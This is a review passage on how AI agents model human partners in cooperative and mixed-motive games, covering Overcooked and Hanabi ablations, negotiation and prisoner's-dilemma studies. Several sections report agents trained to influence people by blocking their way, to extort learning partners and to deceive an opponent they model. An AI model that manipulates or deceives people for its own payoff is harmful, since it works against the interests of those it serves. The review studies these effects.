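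People rated their own contribution about the same whichever partner they had. Their average on the self-rating part of the Teaming Perception Scale was 4.5 with a person, 4.7 with Piers and 4.6 with Rainbow, while their ratings of the partner's contribution fell from 4.4 to 3.9 to 2.4. With Rainbow, people who thought the agent less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (r = −0.36). A low rating of the agent may therefore partly reflect who the person blames for a bad game.

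### Feeling understood without being modelled

People base all these ratings on an agent's moves. When they agree that an agent understands their intentions, they usually mean that it responded to hints as they had hoped. An agent can do this by reasoning about beliefs or by following a simple rule, such as playing the newest card that a hint points to.

The level 1 Off-Belief Learning agent is in the best-rated group of agents, even though it interprets its partner's past moves as random, which is a poor model of a person. It played cards known to be playable more often than any other agent in the study and almost never discarded them, so someone watching it would mostly see it use clear information sensibly.

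It is also hard to tell from the questionnaires whether people felt understood or just had a good impression of the partner overall. People who rate a partner highly on one item of the Perceived Cooperativity Scale mostly rate it highly on the others, and their answers correlate strongly with their ratings of the partner's competence. Attig and colleagues also gave the scale to 133 drivers who use Tesla's trip planner, and the answers were just as consistent, although the planner only recommends routes and charging stops.

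One of the original statements was that the partner could realise the two players had different approaches to reaching the goal. This came closer than the other statements to measuring whether people thought the partner had a model of them. Participants were less confident in their answers to it than to any other statement on the scale, and the answers fitted poorly with the rest, so the researchers removed it. People may be unable to judge from a few games of Hanabi whether a partner has a model of them. Experiments that switch a belief-reasoning component on and off can show more directly whether it makes people feel understood.

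An agent with a good model of the game can also be unpopular if people don't see the point of its moves. Siu and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol, which observers first took for a mistake and later recognised as decisive. People don't need to trust an opponent, but they might stop relying on a teammate who makes a strange move. The researchers therefore suggest either training agents to avoid moves that look like blunders or explaining the moves in advance. Avoiding such moves could lower the score when one of them is the best available.

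Ratings matter even when they are weak evidence about an agent's partner model, because people can refuse to use an agent they dislike. Siu and colleagues expect experts to be among the first to use such systems at work, and experts rated Other-Play most harshly. People who keep playing with an agent they dislike may put in less effort, as those who gave up on Other-Play did, and over a longer period this could lower the score too.

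Human-aware agents may be poorly prepared for people who stop trusting them. Siu and colleagues point out that recordings of games between people probably don't show how someone plays after losing trust in a partner.

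## Experiments that add or remove a belief-reasoning component

The most direct test of belief reasoning is an ablation in which people play with two versions of an agent, one that has the belief-reasoning component and one that doesn't. Researchers have not yet done this with the Hanabi agents Full, Intentional and Outer or with Cross-Environment Co-Play. Agents built on language models are easier to test this way, because the belief reasoning is usually a separate request to the model that researchers can leave out. Researchers have also removed such components in mixed-motive tasks, but the results are easier to interpret when the players share one score.

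### A running description of the partner

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind in a ring-shaped kitchen based on Overcooked. Players fry beef, chop lettuce and assemble three kinds of burger, worth 15, 20 or 25 points. They lose 10 points for missing an order or serving the wrong thing, and beef left too long sets the pan on fire. A game lasts 500 time steps.

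The agent uses GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI. Asking the model for every move would take too long, so a hand-written program controls the agent by default and the model adjusts it in three ways:

- Every 25 time steps, it can give the agent urgent tasks or move an order to the front of the queue.
- It periodically reviews the game and rewrites a short set of guidelines for the agent.
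- Every 75 time steps, the belief component rewrites a description of the person in under 100 words, based on the game so far and the previous description. It covers the person's habits and plans, such as which orders they do first, and suggests how the agent should adjust.

According to one description, the person seemed to put the most urgent orders first and start with the bread. The model's other requests include the latest description. The researchers switched the component off by no longer producing descriptions.

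The researchers recruited 80 people at a university and assigned them to four groups that differed in who could send messages: both the person and the agent, only the person, only the agent, or neither. Everyone played three games with the belief-reasoning component on and three with it off, making this a 4 by 2 design. The two versions of the agent had different colours, but the researchers did not tell participants how they differed. After excluding people who had missing data or played passively, they had 68 participants.

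The table gives the average of each person's best score out of three games, and the average agreement with "I feel the agent understands me" on a five-point scale.

| Who could send messages | People | Best score, component on | Best score, component off | Felt understood, on | Felt understood, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 165.0 | 163.8 | 3.94 | 3.75 |
| Only the person | 17 | 168.5 | 175.6 | 3.59 | 4.00 |
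| Only the agent | 17 | 169.7 | 168.5 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| Neither | 18 | 180.8 | 177.2 | 3.83 | 3.44 |

The component made no significant difference to team scores. Across all 68 people, the averages work out at 171.3 with it and 171.5 without it. Judging by the spread of the scores, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but a gain of more than about 8 points is unlikely.

Using the best of three games gives less weight to early games, when people were still learning. It also leaves out bad games, so if the component mainly prevented occasional disasters, this measure would miss most of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues write that the component reduced failures such as missed orders and fires, but the only figure they give for failures concerns messaging.

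People reported feeling better understood with the component on (p < .001), by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). The effect on how well they felt they understood the agent was smaller (d = 0.18). However, the averages in the table don't fit the first result well. People who could send messages but not receive them felt less understood with the component on, and the difference across all participants is under 0.1 points. If that group's two averages were accidentally swapped, the overall difference would be about 0.28 points, close to the reported effect. The finding that the component made people feel understood is tentative until this is resolved.

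Messaging had a clearer effect on scores. Teams did best without messages and worst when both players could send them. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, and many said messaging got in the way of cooking. Those who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them. They mostly judged the agent by its actions, and felt that it understood them when it took on jobs they were not already doing.

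### The test with a fixed partner

Before the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the agent with and without the component, pairing it with an artificial partner that never changed its approach. The agent averaged 136 points over ten games with the component and 115.5 over ten games without it. They conclude that the component significantly improves performance.

The reported standard deviations, 25.77 and 30.04, do not support that conclusion. The standard error of the difference is

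√(25.77²/10 + 30.04²/10) ≈ 12.5,

so t = 20.5/12.5, or about 1.6. With ten games per version, t would have to be about 2.1 to reach the usual threshold. The component may well have helped, but a difference this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

The component appeared to help with a fixed partner but not with people, though the real difference may be smaller than it seems. The results of the main experiment make a gain of 20 points with people very unlikely, but the true gain with the fixed partner could have been much smaller than 20.

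### A second kitchen and more language models

Many of the same researchers tested an improved agent in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It again used GPT-4o mini, a hand-written program and a removable description of the person. They analysed games by 68 students, 36 of whom played in a version of the ring-shaped kitchen and 32 in a new kitchen based on Asymmetric Advantages. Everyone played two games with each of four agents: the full agent, the same agent without the belief component, and two agents built on standard ways of prompting a language model.

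| Kitchen | Full agent | Without the belief component | Better of the other two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-shaped | 111.5 | 103.2 | 99.0 |
| Based on Asymmetric Advantages | 160.6 | 152.0 | 119.7 |

The component appears to add 8 or 9 points in each kitchen. The researchers call this a significant improvement, but they report no significance test, and each difference is slightly smaller than its standard error would be if the two sets of games were independent. Because the same people played with both versions, comparing each person's scores with the two versions might give a clearer result. Both this experiment and the earlier one are consistent with a gain of a few points.

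In the ring-shaped kitchen, people ranked the full agent highest both for cooperation and as their preferred partner, but in the other kitchen they ranked the version without the component higher on both. That version did 62% of the work there, against 59% for the full agent, and the researchers suggest that people like a partner who does more.

They also tested the component with 17 language models and three rule-based partners, which only prepared beef, only prepared lettuce or only assembled burgers. The average score across the models was 46.6 with the component and 44.2 without it, and only 10 of the 17 models scored higher with it. The gain was small even though such partners should be ideal for a component that describes habits. With DeepSeek-R1, for example, the agent correctly worked out early in a game that its partner specialised in beef. GPT-4o mini gained 3 points, compared with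 20 in the earlier test, but the agent and the partners had also changed.

Some of the differences for individual models were large. GPT-4o gained 21 points and the largest version of DeepSeek-R1 gained 18, while o3-mini lost 11 at its highest reasoning setting and gained 6 at its lowest. The researchers suggest the component can do harm when a model is poor at theory of mind. But many of these scores have standard errors of 5 to 9 points, and across 17 comparisons chance would probably produce some large differences in both directions.

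### An ablation that removes too much

*DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a much larger effect. Its agent combines two language models. A small, fast one chooses the agent's next task, such as chopping a tomato or cooking a particular soup. A larger, slower one, GPT-4o, uses the person's behaviour to estimate first what they know about the recipes and tools, then their general style (such as whether they prefer to complete whole orders alone), and finally what they intend to do next.

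In the first experiment, a person followed a fixed strategy in three kitchens, with five games per agent in each.

| Agent | Ring | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 121 | 101 | 104 |
| Full agent with Qwen-72B instead of GPT-4o | 100 | 95 | 105 |
| Without the partner reasoning | 44 | 23 | 9 |
| HLAgent, an earlier language-model agent | 99 | 60 | 87 |

In the second, 30 people played however they liked. Li and colleagues report the same general pattern in the scores. They also asked the players to rate, on a five-point scale, the agent's skill, how smoothly the pair worked together and how well the agent understood them. The full agent averaged between 4.0 and 4.1 in the three kitchens, while the version without partner reasoning averaged between 2.0 and 2.2.

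These differences are far too large to be due to chance. But the larger model in this design is used only to reason about the partner, so removing that reasoning appears to leave the small model controlling the agent alone. The reduced agent took redundant actions, blocked the way and let dishes burn, and not all of these mistakes come from misjudging a partner. HLAgent also lacks this kind of partner reasoning, yet it did far better than the reduced agent. A fairer comparison would keep GPT-4o and ask it for general advice about the kitchen instead of about the person.

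Li and colleagues also ran a narrower ablation, removing one stage of the reasoning at a time. The full agent scored highest in every kitchen. Leaving out the person's intentions hurt most in Quick, and leaving out their style had a marked effect in Bottleneck, which has a narrow passage. These versions still had some help from the larger model, so the ablation is better evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. But the partner was again a person following a fixed strategy, which removes much of what makes people hard to predict.

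In the games with people, none of these three studies used a model trained to reason at length, so their results could underestimate what a component built on a current model would add. Earlier evidence from *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* also suggests a benefit is possible, since its agent scored higher with people when it relied more on prediction.

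### Reasoning at mismatched depths

Belief reasoning can also go wrong when both players do it. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the term "order" for how deeply an agent reasons about its partner. An order 0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings and does not predict its actions. An order 1 agent assumes that its partner is of order 0, predicts the partner's action and responds to it. An order 2 agent assumes that its partner is of order 1, and so on. Two agents are matched if their orders differ by exactly one, because the deeper reasoner is then right about its partner's order. Two agents of the same order are mismatched.

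Their simplest game shows why this matters. Two players each choose A or B at the same time. They earn 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Suppose both have just chosen A:

- An order 0 agent sees that its partner chose A and switches to B.
- An order 1 agent expects its partner to switch to B, so it stays with A.
- An order 2 agent expects its partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

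Two order 0 agents fail again because both switch, and two order 1 agents fail again because both stay put, each expecting the other to switch. An order 0 agent and an order 1 agent choose differently and can keep doing so, so making one agent in an order 1 pair reason less would solve the problem.

Mu and colleagues tested this with agents based on Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta. Besides the game above, they used two small grids where the players must reach their targets without blocking each other, and a symmetrical version of Cramped Room where the players deliver a soup. They ran every pairing 30 times.

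They also built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order. It keeps three imaginary partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and has each of them predict the real partner's next action. After seeing what the partner does, it records which predictions were wrong. It then uses the record in one of two ways:

- **Follow-the-Leader** uses the prediction of the imaginary partner with the fewest mistakes so far.
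- **Hedge** gives each imaginary partner a weight and multiplies it by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, after every mistake. It chooses one at random in proportion to the weights. If only the order 0 prediction is right on the first turn, the chance of choosing it next time rises from 33% to 58%.

The table gives the ranges of average results. The first game has a maximum score of 75. For the other three, the figures are the time steps needed to finish, so lower is better. Their limits are 30, 30 and 100 steps.

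| Pair | A-or-B game, points | Wider grid, steps | Narrower grid, steps | Overcooked, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched orders | 0 | 23–30 | 30 | 84–100 |
| Matched orders | 75 | 6 | 7–8 | 44–51 |
| Follow-the-Leader with a fixed-order partner | 70–75 | 6–8 | 7–11 | 44–52 |
| Hedge with a fixed-order partner | 70–73 | 6–8 | 8–10 | 46–58 |
| Two Follow-the-Leader agents | 0 | 21 | 27 | 51 |
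| Two Hedge agents | 68 | 8 | 9 | 51 |

The adaptive agent does almost as well with a fixed-order partner as an agent that was matched to that partner from the start. But two Follow-the-Leader agents adapting to each other fail completely in the first game, probably because they start in the same position and update in the same way, so they keep making the same choice. Hedge's random choices eventually break the tie.

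The tasks probably exaggerate how often this happens. All of them are symmetrical or cramped, so the players must constantly decide who gives way. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the first game, so that two of the three choices would work whatever the partner did, and also made the model's answers more random. Mismatched pairs then scored 41 to 66 points, compared with 47 to 74 for matched pairs. In a large kitchen with plenty of useful jobs, mismatched orders may hardly affect how well two agents work together.

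Another Overcooked test paired different kinds of agents with one another, including a planning program and an agent from population-based training. The adaptive agents needed 48 and 49 steps on average, about the same as the population-trained agent's 49, while fixed order 1 agents needed 56. The adaptive agents mostly classed the planner and the population-trained agent as order 0.

No people took part in any of these experiments. Mu and colleagues stop at order 2 because earlier studies suggest that people rarely reason more deeply than that, but they don't test whether a person's order stays constant long enough to estimate.

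### Inferring intent to choose a strategy

The agent in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* infers its partner's intent to choose among best responses trained in advance, and it does not use a language model. The researchers first trained ten pairs of agents with different random rewards, then grouped the pairs by how well agents from different pairs played together. The similarity of two pairs is their cross-play score divided by the average of their self-play scores. If both pairs average 200 on their own and 150 when mixed, their similarity is 0.75. The researchers then trained a best response to each group.

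During a game, a general network trained on all the partners predicts the current partner's intentions, as do other networks that were each trained on a single group of partners. There are 44 possible intentions, such as picking up an onion from a pile or putting one in a pot. The agent finds the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's so far and plays the best response to that group.

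In seven kitchens, the researchers compared the new agent with a single best response to all ten pairs. The new agent matched or beat the single best response in six kitchens when the players could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when their view was restricted, though overall scores were lower with the restricted view. Removing either the selection step or the grouping lowered the average score.

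This shows that an agent with several specialised strategies needs a good way to choose between them, but it is weaker evidence that the agent must infer intentions to do so. The average score was similar when the researchers replaced the 44 intentions with 11 or 6 broader ones, and even when the networks predicted only the partner's next basic action, such as moving left. Predicting intentions had a small advantage over predicting basic actions, so it may help a little, but most of the benefit seems to come from recognising patterns of behaviour.

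The test partners were ten artificial agents, not people, and none had been in the training pool. Like the training partners, they had been trained with random rewards, so they may have resembled those partners more than people would.

Hedayatian and colleagues tested for partner modelling in agents with no removable component (in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). They trained Overcooked agents with five different partner pools, then compared each agent's score with one partner for a whole game to its score when a different partner took over halfway. An agent that has adjusted to its first partner should lose points after the switch. Agents that lost more also tended to do better with unfamiliar artificial partners (rank correlation 0.7), whereas variety in the partners' behaviour did not predict better play. With only five pools, however, a correlation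 this high would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

### Why people may benefit less than fixed partners

Unlike rule-based partners, people can change how they play. They can adapt to an agent's odd habits, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, so a pair may do well even without the belief-reasoning component. They may also change their own habits just as the agent adjusts to them, so the agent's description of them is out of date by the time it is used. The failure of two Follow-the-Leader agents is an extreme example of this second problem.

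Delays make it more likely that a description is out of date. In the 2024 experiment, the agent could produce at most six descriptions in a 500-step game and had none for the first 75 steps. In the follow-up, when the agent played alone, GPT-4o mini took about 2 seconds to answer, o3-mini took 7, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B took 15, or 60 time steps. A model that reasons better about people may therefore give its advice too late. The hand-written program also leaves little for the language model to improve. Playing alone without a language model, the program scored 65 points, more than any version with one.

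Scores near the maximum would also hide a benefit. This is most plausible for the 2024 experiment, which used each person's best game. In the ring-shaped kitchen, average scores in the follow-up were well below those best scores, so there was probably more room for improvement, and a small gain appeared there.

Switching the component off may not have removed all the reasoning about the person. In both experiments, the instructions for the agent's periodic review include the question of how it should coordinate with the human player. The version without the component kept this review and based it on the same record of the game. The experiments therefore measured the value of an extra description of the person, which could be much smaller than the value of reasoning about the person at all.

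A better test would keep the number of requests to the language model the same in both versions, but one version would reason about the person and the other only about the kitchen. It would use every game instead of the best one, and enough people to detect a gain of about 5 points. Researchers could also delay the descriptions by different amounts to see how much of their value depends on speed.

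## Experiments in games where interests partly conflict

When two players share one score, an agent cannot raise its own payoff without raising the person's. When their payoffs differ, the agent can use an accurate model of the person to help, bargain with or take advantage of them. Studies that test the same agents in both kinds of game provide the best evidence about which results from shared-score games still hold when payoffs differ.

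### Household tasks with private goals

In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), language models work in a simulated house, mostly in teams of two or three. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms and send only a few messages, and each knows things the others do not, such as which cabinet an object belongs on. In the cooperative tasks, the agents share one goal. In the mixed-motive tasks, they also have private goals, which do not directly oppose the shared goal but compete with it for turns and messages.

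The researchers accepted a task only if agents could complete it when every agent had all the information. Failures should therefore mostly reflect how agents handle private information, rather than how well they perform actions such as opening a fridge. Seven models attempted each task three times, in a standard set and a harder one. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Model | Standard, cooperative | Standard, mixed-motive | Hard, cooperative | Hard, mixed-motive |
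|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 53.0 | 22.2 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Gemini-Flash | 43.9 | 40.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| o3 | 13.6 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.6 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 9.3 |

In the standard set, Gemini-Pro succeeded less than half as often when agents had private goals, while Gemini-Flash did about equally well in both kinds of task. The average across all seven models fell from 22% to 15%, but without Gemini-Pro it fell only from 16% to 14%. The researchers generated the two kinds of task separately instead of adding private goals to existing cooperative tasks, so the tasks may differ in other ways.

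In the hard set, four of the seven models scored higher on the mixed-motive tasks than on the cooperative ones, but this means very little because the scores seem to come from few tasks. Juneja and colleagues describe sets of 150 tasks, but the reported percentages are consistent only with 22 cooperative and 18 mixed-motive tasks in each set. If those counts are right, GPT-5.4 succeeded in two of 66 attempts at the cooperative tasks (3.0%) and two of 54 at the mixed-motive tasks (3.7%).

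The difference is clearer in the failed games. In cooperative tasks, a useful fact usually failed to reach the partner who needed it. One agent knew the right cabinet but named it only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In mixed-motive tasks, agents also had to judge whether to share a fact. Some announced their private goals immediately, which made them easy for partners to block or undo. Others pursued their private goals so eagerly that they damaged the common plan. Hanabi never requires this judgement, because nobody has a reason to use a true hint against the player who gave it.

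At the end of each game, the researchers asked the agents what their partners knew. In the hard set, the models answered 45% of these questions correctly on average but completed only 5% of the tasks. The two figures are hard to compare, since a task requires a long series of good decisions rather than a single answer. Still, they are consistent with Ramesh and colleagues' finding that accurate information about beliefs did not always improve a model's play in Hanabi.

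### One partner model in three kinds of game

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, tested an agent built on GPT-4 in cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive games. Its model of another player consists of hypotheses in ordinary language, such as that the player always defects. GPT-4 uses each hypothesis to predict what the player will do next. The hypothesis has a value V, which changes after every prediction:

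V ← V + 0.3 (r − V),

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent treats a hypothesis as confirmed once V reaches 0.7, and until then it normally plans around its latest guess. If V starts at 0, confirmation takes four correct predictions in a row (0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76). A single wrong prediction then cuts V to 0.23, so the agent is slow to commit to a hypothesis and quick to drop it.

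For comparison, the researchers used an otherwise identical agent that plans without this component. All the other players were programs. The table gives each agent's average reward across these programs, calculated from Cross and colleagues' results. Each game has its own scale, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Game | Programs | With the partner model | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
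| Cooking (common-interest) | 3 | 518 | 384 |
| Rock-paper-scissors (zero-sum) | 9 | 45 | 13 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma (mixed-motive) | 10 | 41 | 38 |

The partner model helped in all three games, but least in the mixed-motive one, where its value depended on the partner:

- **A partner who copies the agent's last move.** The agent averaged 52.5 with the partner model and 42.2 without it, because it cooperated more consistently.
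- **A partner who always defects.** It averaged 21.9 and 22.5. Predicting the defection did not help, since the agent had no way to change it.
- **A partner who cooperates at first and then defects.** It did worse with the partner model, averaging 20.9 instead of 24.9, perhaps because it kept trying to restore cooperation.
- **A partner who defects at first and can later switch to copying.** It averaged 42.1 and 36.8. The agent defected until the partner switched, then cooperated and forgave occasional lapses.

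Cross and colleagues call the last of these tactics corrective punishment. An Overcooked player never needs it, because punishing a partner would also reduce the player's own score.

An agent trained with an older reinforcement-learning method earned more overall than this agent in the prisoner's dilemma. Players in this version walk around a map collecting tokens that stand for cooperating or defecting, and Cross and colleagues suggest that the other agent earned more because it was better at collecting them. They add that an agent with fixed habits can do well in this game without identifying its partner, so the partner model was less useful.

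The full agent also uses GPT-4 more, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. A game of rock-paper-scissors cost about $10 with the partner model and $4 without it. The results are averages over only five games per program. They cover the agent's own reward but not its partners'.

### Deeper reasoning and the division of gains

De Weerd and colleagues at the University of Groningen have studied the same question with agents that reason to different depths (order 0, 1 or 2). The orders are defined much as they are for Mu and colleagues' agents.

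*Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, covers the cooperative case. Two players each have a counter on a grid of nine squares. Only the Sender knows where both counters should end up, and the Sender can tell the Receiver only by moving their own counter around first.

Two order 0 agents can easily misunderstand each other. Suppose the Sender moves right, up, left and left, and the Receiver guesses the wrong square. The Sender learns that this path makes the Receiver go to that square, but the Receiver learns that the path does *not* mean that square and will go somewhere else next time. An order 1 Receiver can do better by considering what it would have sent in the Sender's place. For example, it can infer that an unfamiliar path probably refers to a goal for which the pair has no signal yet.

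In the simulations, order 1 and order 2 reasoning could help pairs establish a code sooner, depending on which player used it, but in some cases pairs cooperated better with less reasoning. De Weerd and colleagues expected deeper reasoning to be of little use once a pair has a working code, since neither player then has a reason to change it.

Deeper reasoning about other players can help much more in competition. *Theory of mind in the Mod game* describes earlier simulations in which order 2 reasoning greatly benefited agents in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The Mod game is a larger version of rock-paper-scissors in which players choose positions on a circle and score by being exactly one step ahead of another player. Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge found that people playing it against computer agents adjusted their depth of reasoning to suit their opponent.

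Agents of a similar design have also negotiated in a game called Colored Trails. Two players trade the coloured chips they need to cross a board, and each has a private goal to reach. Reaching the goal is worth the most, but every unused chip is worth 50 points. A trade can therefore benefit both players, but each still wants to give away as little as possible.

Two order 0 agents can make good trades, but each does better by changing its offers more slowly than the other. If neither changes its offers at all, the negotiation fails. An order 1 agent prevents this failure by taking the other's goal into account, but a stubborn order 0 partner gets the larger share. When an order 2 agent negotiates with an order 1 agent, the order 2 agent gets the larger share. Two order 2 agents divide the gains fairly evenly.

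An agent that works out what its partner wants and accommodates it loses nothing in Hanabi, but in Colored Trails it may make the concessions needed for an agreement while its partner gets most of the benefit. A joint score would not show this, because the order 1 agent improves the pair's combined outcome when it keeps a negotiation from failing.

Twenty-seven students played eight games with each type of agent. They gained about 60 points more than order 0 agents, about 50 fewer than order 1 agents, and about the same as order 2 agents. Their offers looked most like order 2 reasoning when their partner was an order 2 agent.

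What an agent stands to gain can also bias its model of its partner. *Mind or Message?* examines this in 160 simulated negotiations in ordinary language.

The agents in *Mind or Message?* (2026) almost always reached a deal, but they lost 20.5% of the combined value the two sides could have had. In 76.6% of deals, they missed the issue on which both sides wanted exactly the same thing.

The researchers then changed one factor at a time and kept the transcripts otherwise fixed. When they changed only what the agent reading the transcript stood to gain, its estimate of the other side's preferences shifted, even though the evidence about them was the same. Rewriting the tone of the messages had much less effect. Common-interest games cannot reveal this error in estimating preferences, because an agent already knows that its partner wants the same score.

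### What people want from a partner in Coins

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) studies how people react to agents in a mixed-motive game called Coins. Two players of different colours move around a room where coins of both colours appear. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players take whatever they can, about half the coins each one takes are the other's colour, so their losses cancel their gains and both score zero on average. They do best if they each collect only their own colour.

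The researchers trained selfish agents, which cared only about their own points, and prosocial agents, which also valued their partner's. They made a clumsy version of each by replacing half its moves with random ones. All the agents trained in self-play, without recordings of human play.

In the first two studies, about 100 people each played three one-minute games with every agent. They rated how warm and competent each agent seemed and said which of their last two partners they preferred. People preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones, and the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient one. They tended to prefer agents they had scored higher with, but their ratings of warmth and competence predicted their preferences better than the scores did.

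In the third study, 301 people played one game with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. Each extra unit of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds of choosing the agent, while perceived competence made no significant difference. A model based on the ratings fit people's choices better than one based on their scores (0.24 versus 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1).

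In the first two studies, people liked an agent less the more competent it seemed, once the analysis took warmth into account, which McKee and colleagues had not expected. A likely reason is that an efficient selfish agent takes more of the other player's coins. A selfish partner's mistakes in Coins can therefore help the other player, whereas a partner's mistakes in Hanabi lose points for both players.

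The selfish agents made people angry. Some people felt guilty about exploiting the prosocial agents, and a participant who had stolen coins from a clumsy one wrote, "I feel kind of bad." But guilt did not always stop people from taking the coins, and an agent that people like may also be easy to exploit.

### Influencing a human partner

Carroll and colleagues' human-aware agent learned to work around people's habits, whereas Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to change what people do. These agents learned entirely from recordings of people playing Overcooked together, without practising in a simulator.

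In the first experiment, one task gave double points for soups that the person delivered. None of the recordings showed a player successfully steering a partner towards this, but some showed a player putting an unwanted plate on a counter, and others showed a player changing plans to pick up a nearby plate. The training method estimates how many points each action leads to in the long run, so it can learn from these separate recordings that a plate near the person makes them more likely to serve the soup, which earns points. The agent learned to leave a plate beside its partner and then go to fetch ingredients.

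In the second experiment, tomato soups earned double points, but in the recordings for this task, only one of the two players knew about the bonus. The agent estimated its partner's current strategy from their recent moves. If the person seemed to be heading for the onions, the agent blocked their way, and once they turned to the tomatoes, it went back to cooking.

Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games per kitchen with each. In both experiments, the new agents scored higher than agents that imitated the recordings. In the first experiment, they also outscored Fictitious Co-Play. To check whether influence explained the higher scores, Hong and colleagues paired the agents from the second experiment with a program that always fetched onions. All the agents then scored about the same, which suggests that the new agent's advantage came from changing its partner's behaviour.

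The researchers also found that pairs earned much more in the last 100 time steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence of influence, because no pair can deliver a soup until it has filled a pot and waited for it to cook.

Blocking a partner's way to the onions helps them only if they share the bonus. Suppose two players have time to deliver either ten onion soups or seven tomato soups, and a soup normally gives each player 20 points.

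| Who receives the tomato bonus | Onion soups: agent, person | Tomato soups: agent, person |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 200, 200 | 280, 280 |
| Only the agent | 200, 200 | 280, 140 |

In both cases, switching to tomatoes raises the agent's reward from 200 to 280, so training would teach it to block the onions. In the second case, the person loses 60 points. The agent could model and influence the person equally well in both cases, and only the payoffs determine whether the person should welcome the influence.

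Hong and colleagues warn that influence can also do harm when an agent is wrong about what people value. This can happen even in Overcooked, where someone who prefers onion soup may not want the extra points if getting them means cooking something else. Yu and colleagues give a similar example of players who love tomatoes.

### Agents that extort each other into cooperating

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player can use influence to take most of the gains. Take the payoffs from earlier: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose an agent chooses its next move according to what happened in the last round:

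| Last round | Chance that the agent cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the partner always defects, both players soon get 1 per round. If the partner always cooperates, the agent cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average, so the partner gets 21/11, or about 1.9, and the agent gets 41/11, or about 3.7. A partner that learns its best response will therefore cooperate and get less than the agent, which game theorists call extortion.

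In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that learning to identify partners makes an agent open to extortion. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas and could use the whole history of the game to choose each move. They played half their training games with another learning agent and half with simple programs, each with its own fixed chances of cooperating. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had. They ended up cooperating with each other under two training methods.

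The researchers investigated why in three steps:

1. They trained an agent only with the simple programs. It learned to work out a program's strategy during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent's network and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using the first agent's habit of adapting to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They paired two extorting agents and let them continue learning. Each agent's pressure made the other more cooperative, first within a game and then over further training.

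Two ablations ended in mutual defection. In one, the researchers told each agent at the start of the game which simple program it faced or that its partner was another learner. The agents no longer had to infer this from their partner's moves, so they did not develop the adaptability that makes extortion possible, and they had no incentive to stop defecting. In the other, the agents trained only with another learner. This ablation also removed some preliminary training on games between the simple programs, so it changed more than the variety of partners.

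Bassan and colleagues showed that extra information can make players worse off when their interests differ, and the first ablation is an example. Its agents had perfectly accurate information about their partners but earned less than agents that had to learn about their partners themselves.

These are simulations of one simple game, and cooperation emerged only because both sides could learn to extort. The frozen agent in the second step could not learn to extort in return. It resembles a released agent that adapts during a game but whose network no longer changes. People who play such an agent many times might also learn to extort it, although Weis and colleagues did not test this.

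### What carries over from games with a shared score

Predicting the other player seems to be the ability that carries over best from cooperative games to games where interests conflict. In Cross and colleagues' experiments, the same way of testing hypotheses about another player worked in a cooking game, rock-paper-scissors and parts of the prisoner's dilemma. Albrecht and Stone likewise observe that methods for predicting actions mostly work the same way whether or not the players' goals agree.

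The ability to adapt to unfamiliar play probably carries over to games with conflict too. Strouse and colleagues trained Overcooked agents with a varied pool of partners to prepare them for strangers, and varied training also enabled Weis and colleagues' agents to identify a new partner's strategy within a game. However, almost all the evidence from games with conflict comes from programs playing with other programs.

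Common-interest games leave at least four other matters untested:

- **Honesty.** In Hanabi, nobody gains by misleading a partner. One of Cross and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors opponents was meant to watch what the agent collected and choose the counter to it. The best reply is to pretend to collect one thing and then switch, so a good model of this opponent is a means of deceiving it. Top, de Weerd and colleagues, in *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, study a version of the Mod game in which players can signal to each other. They note that the game has a cooperative strategy but that players rarely use it.
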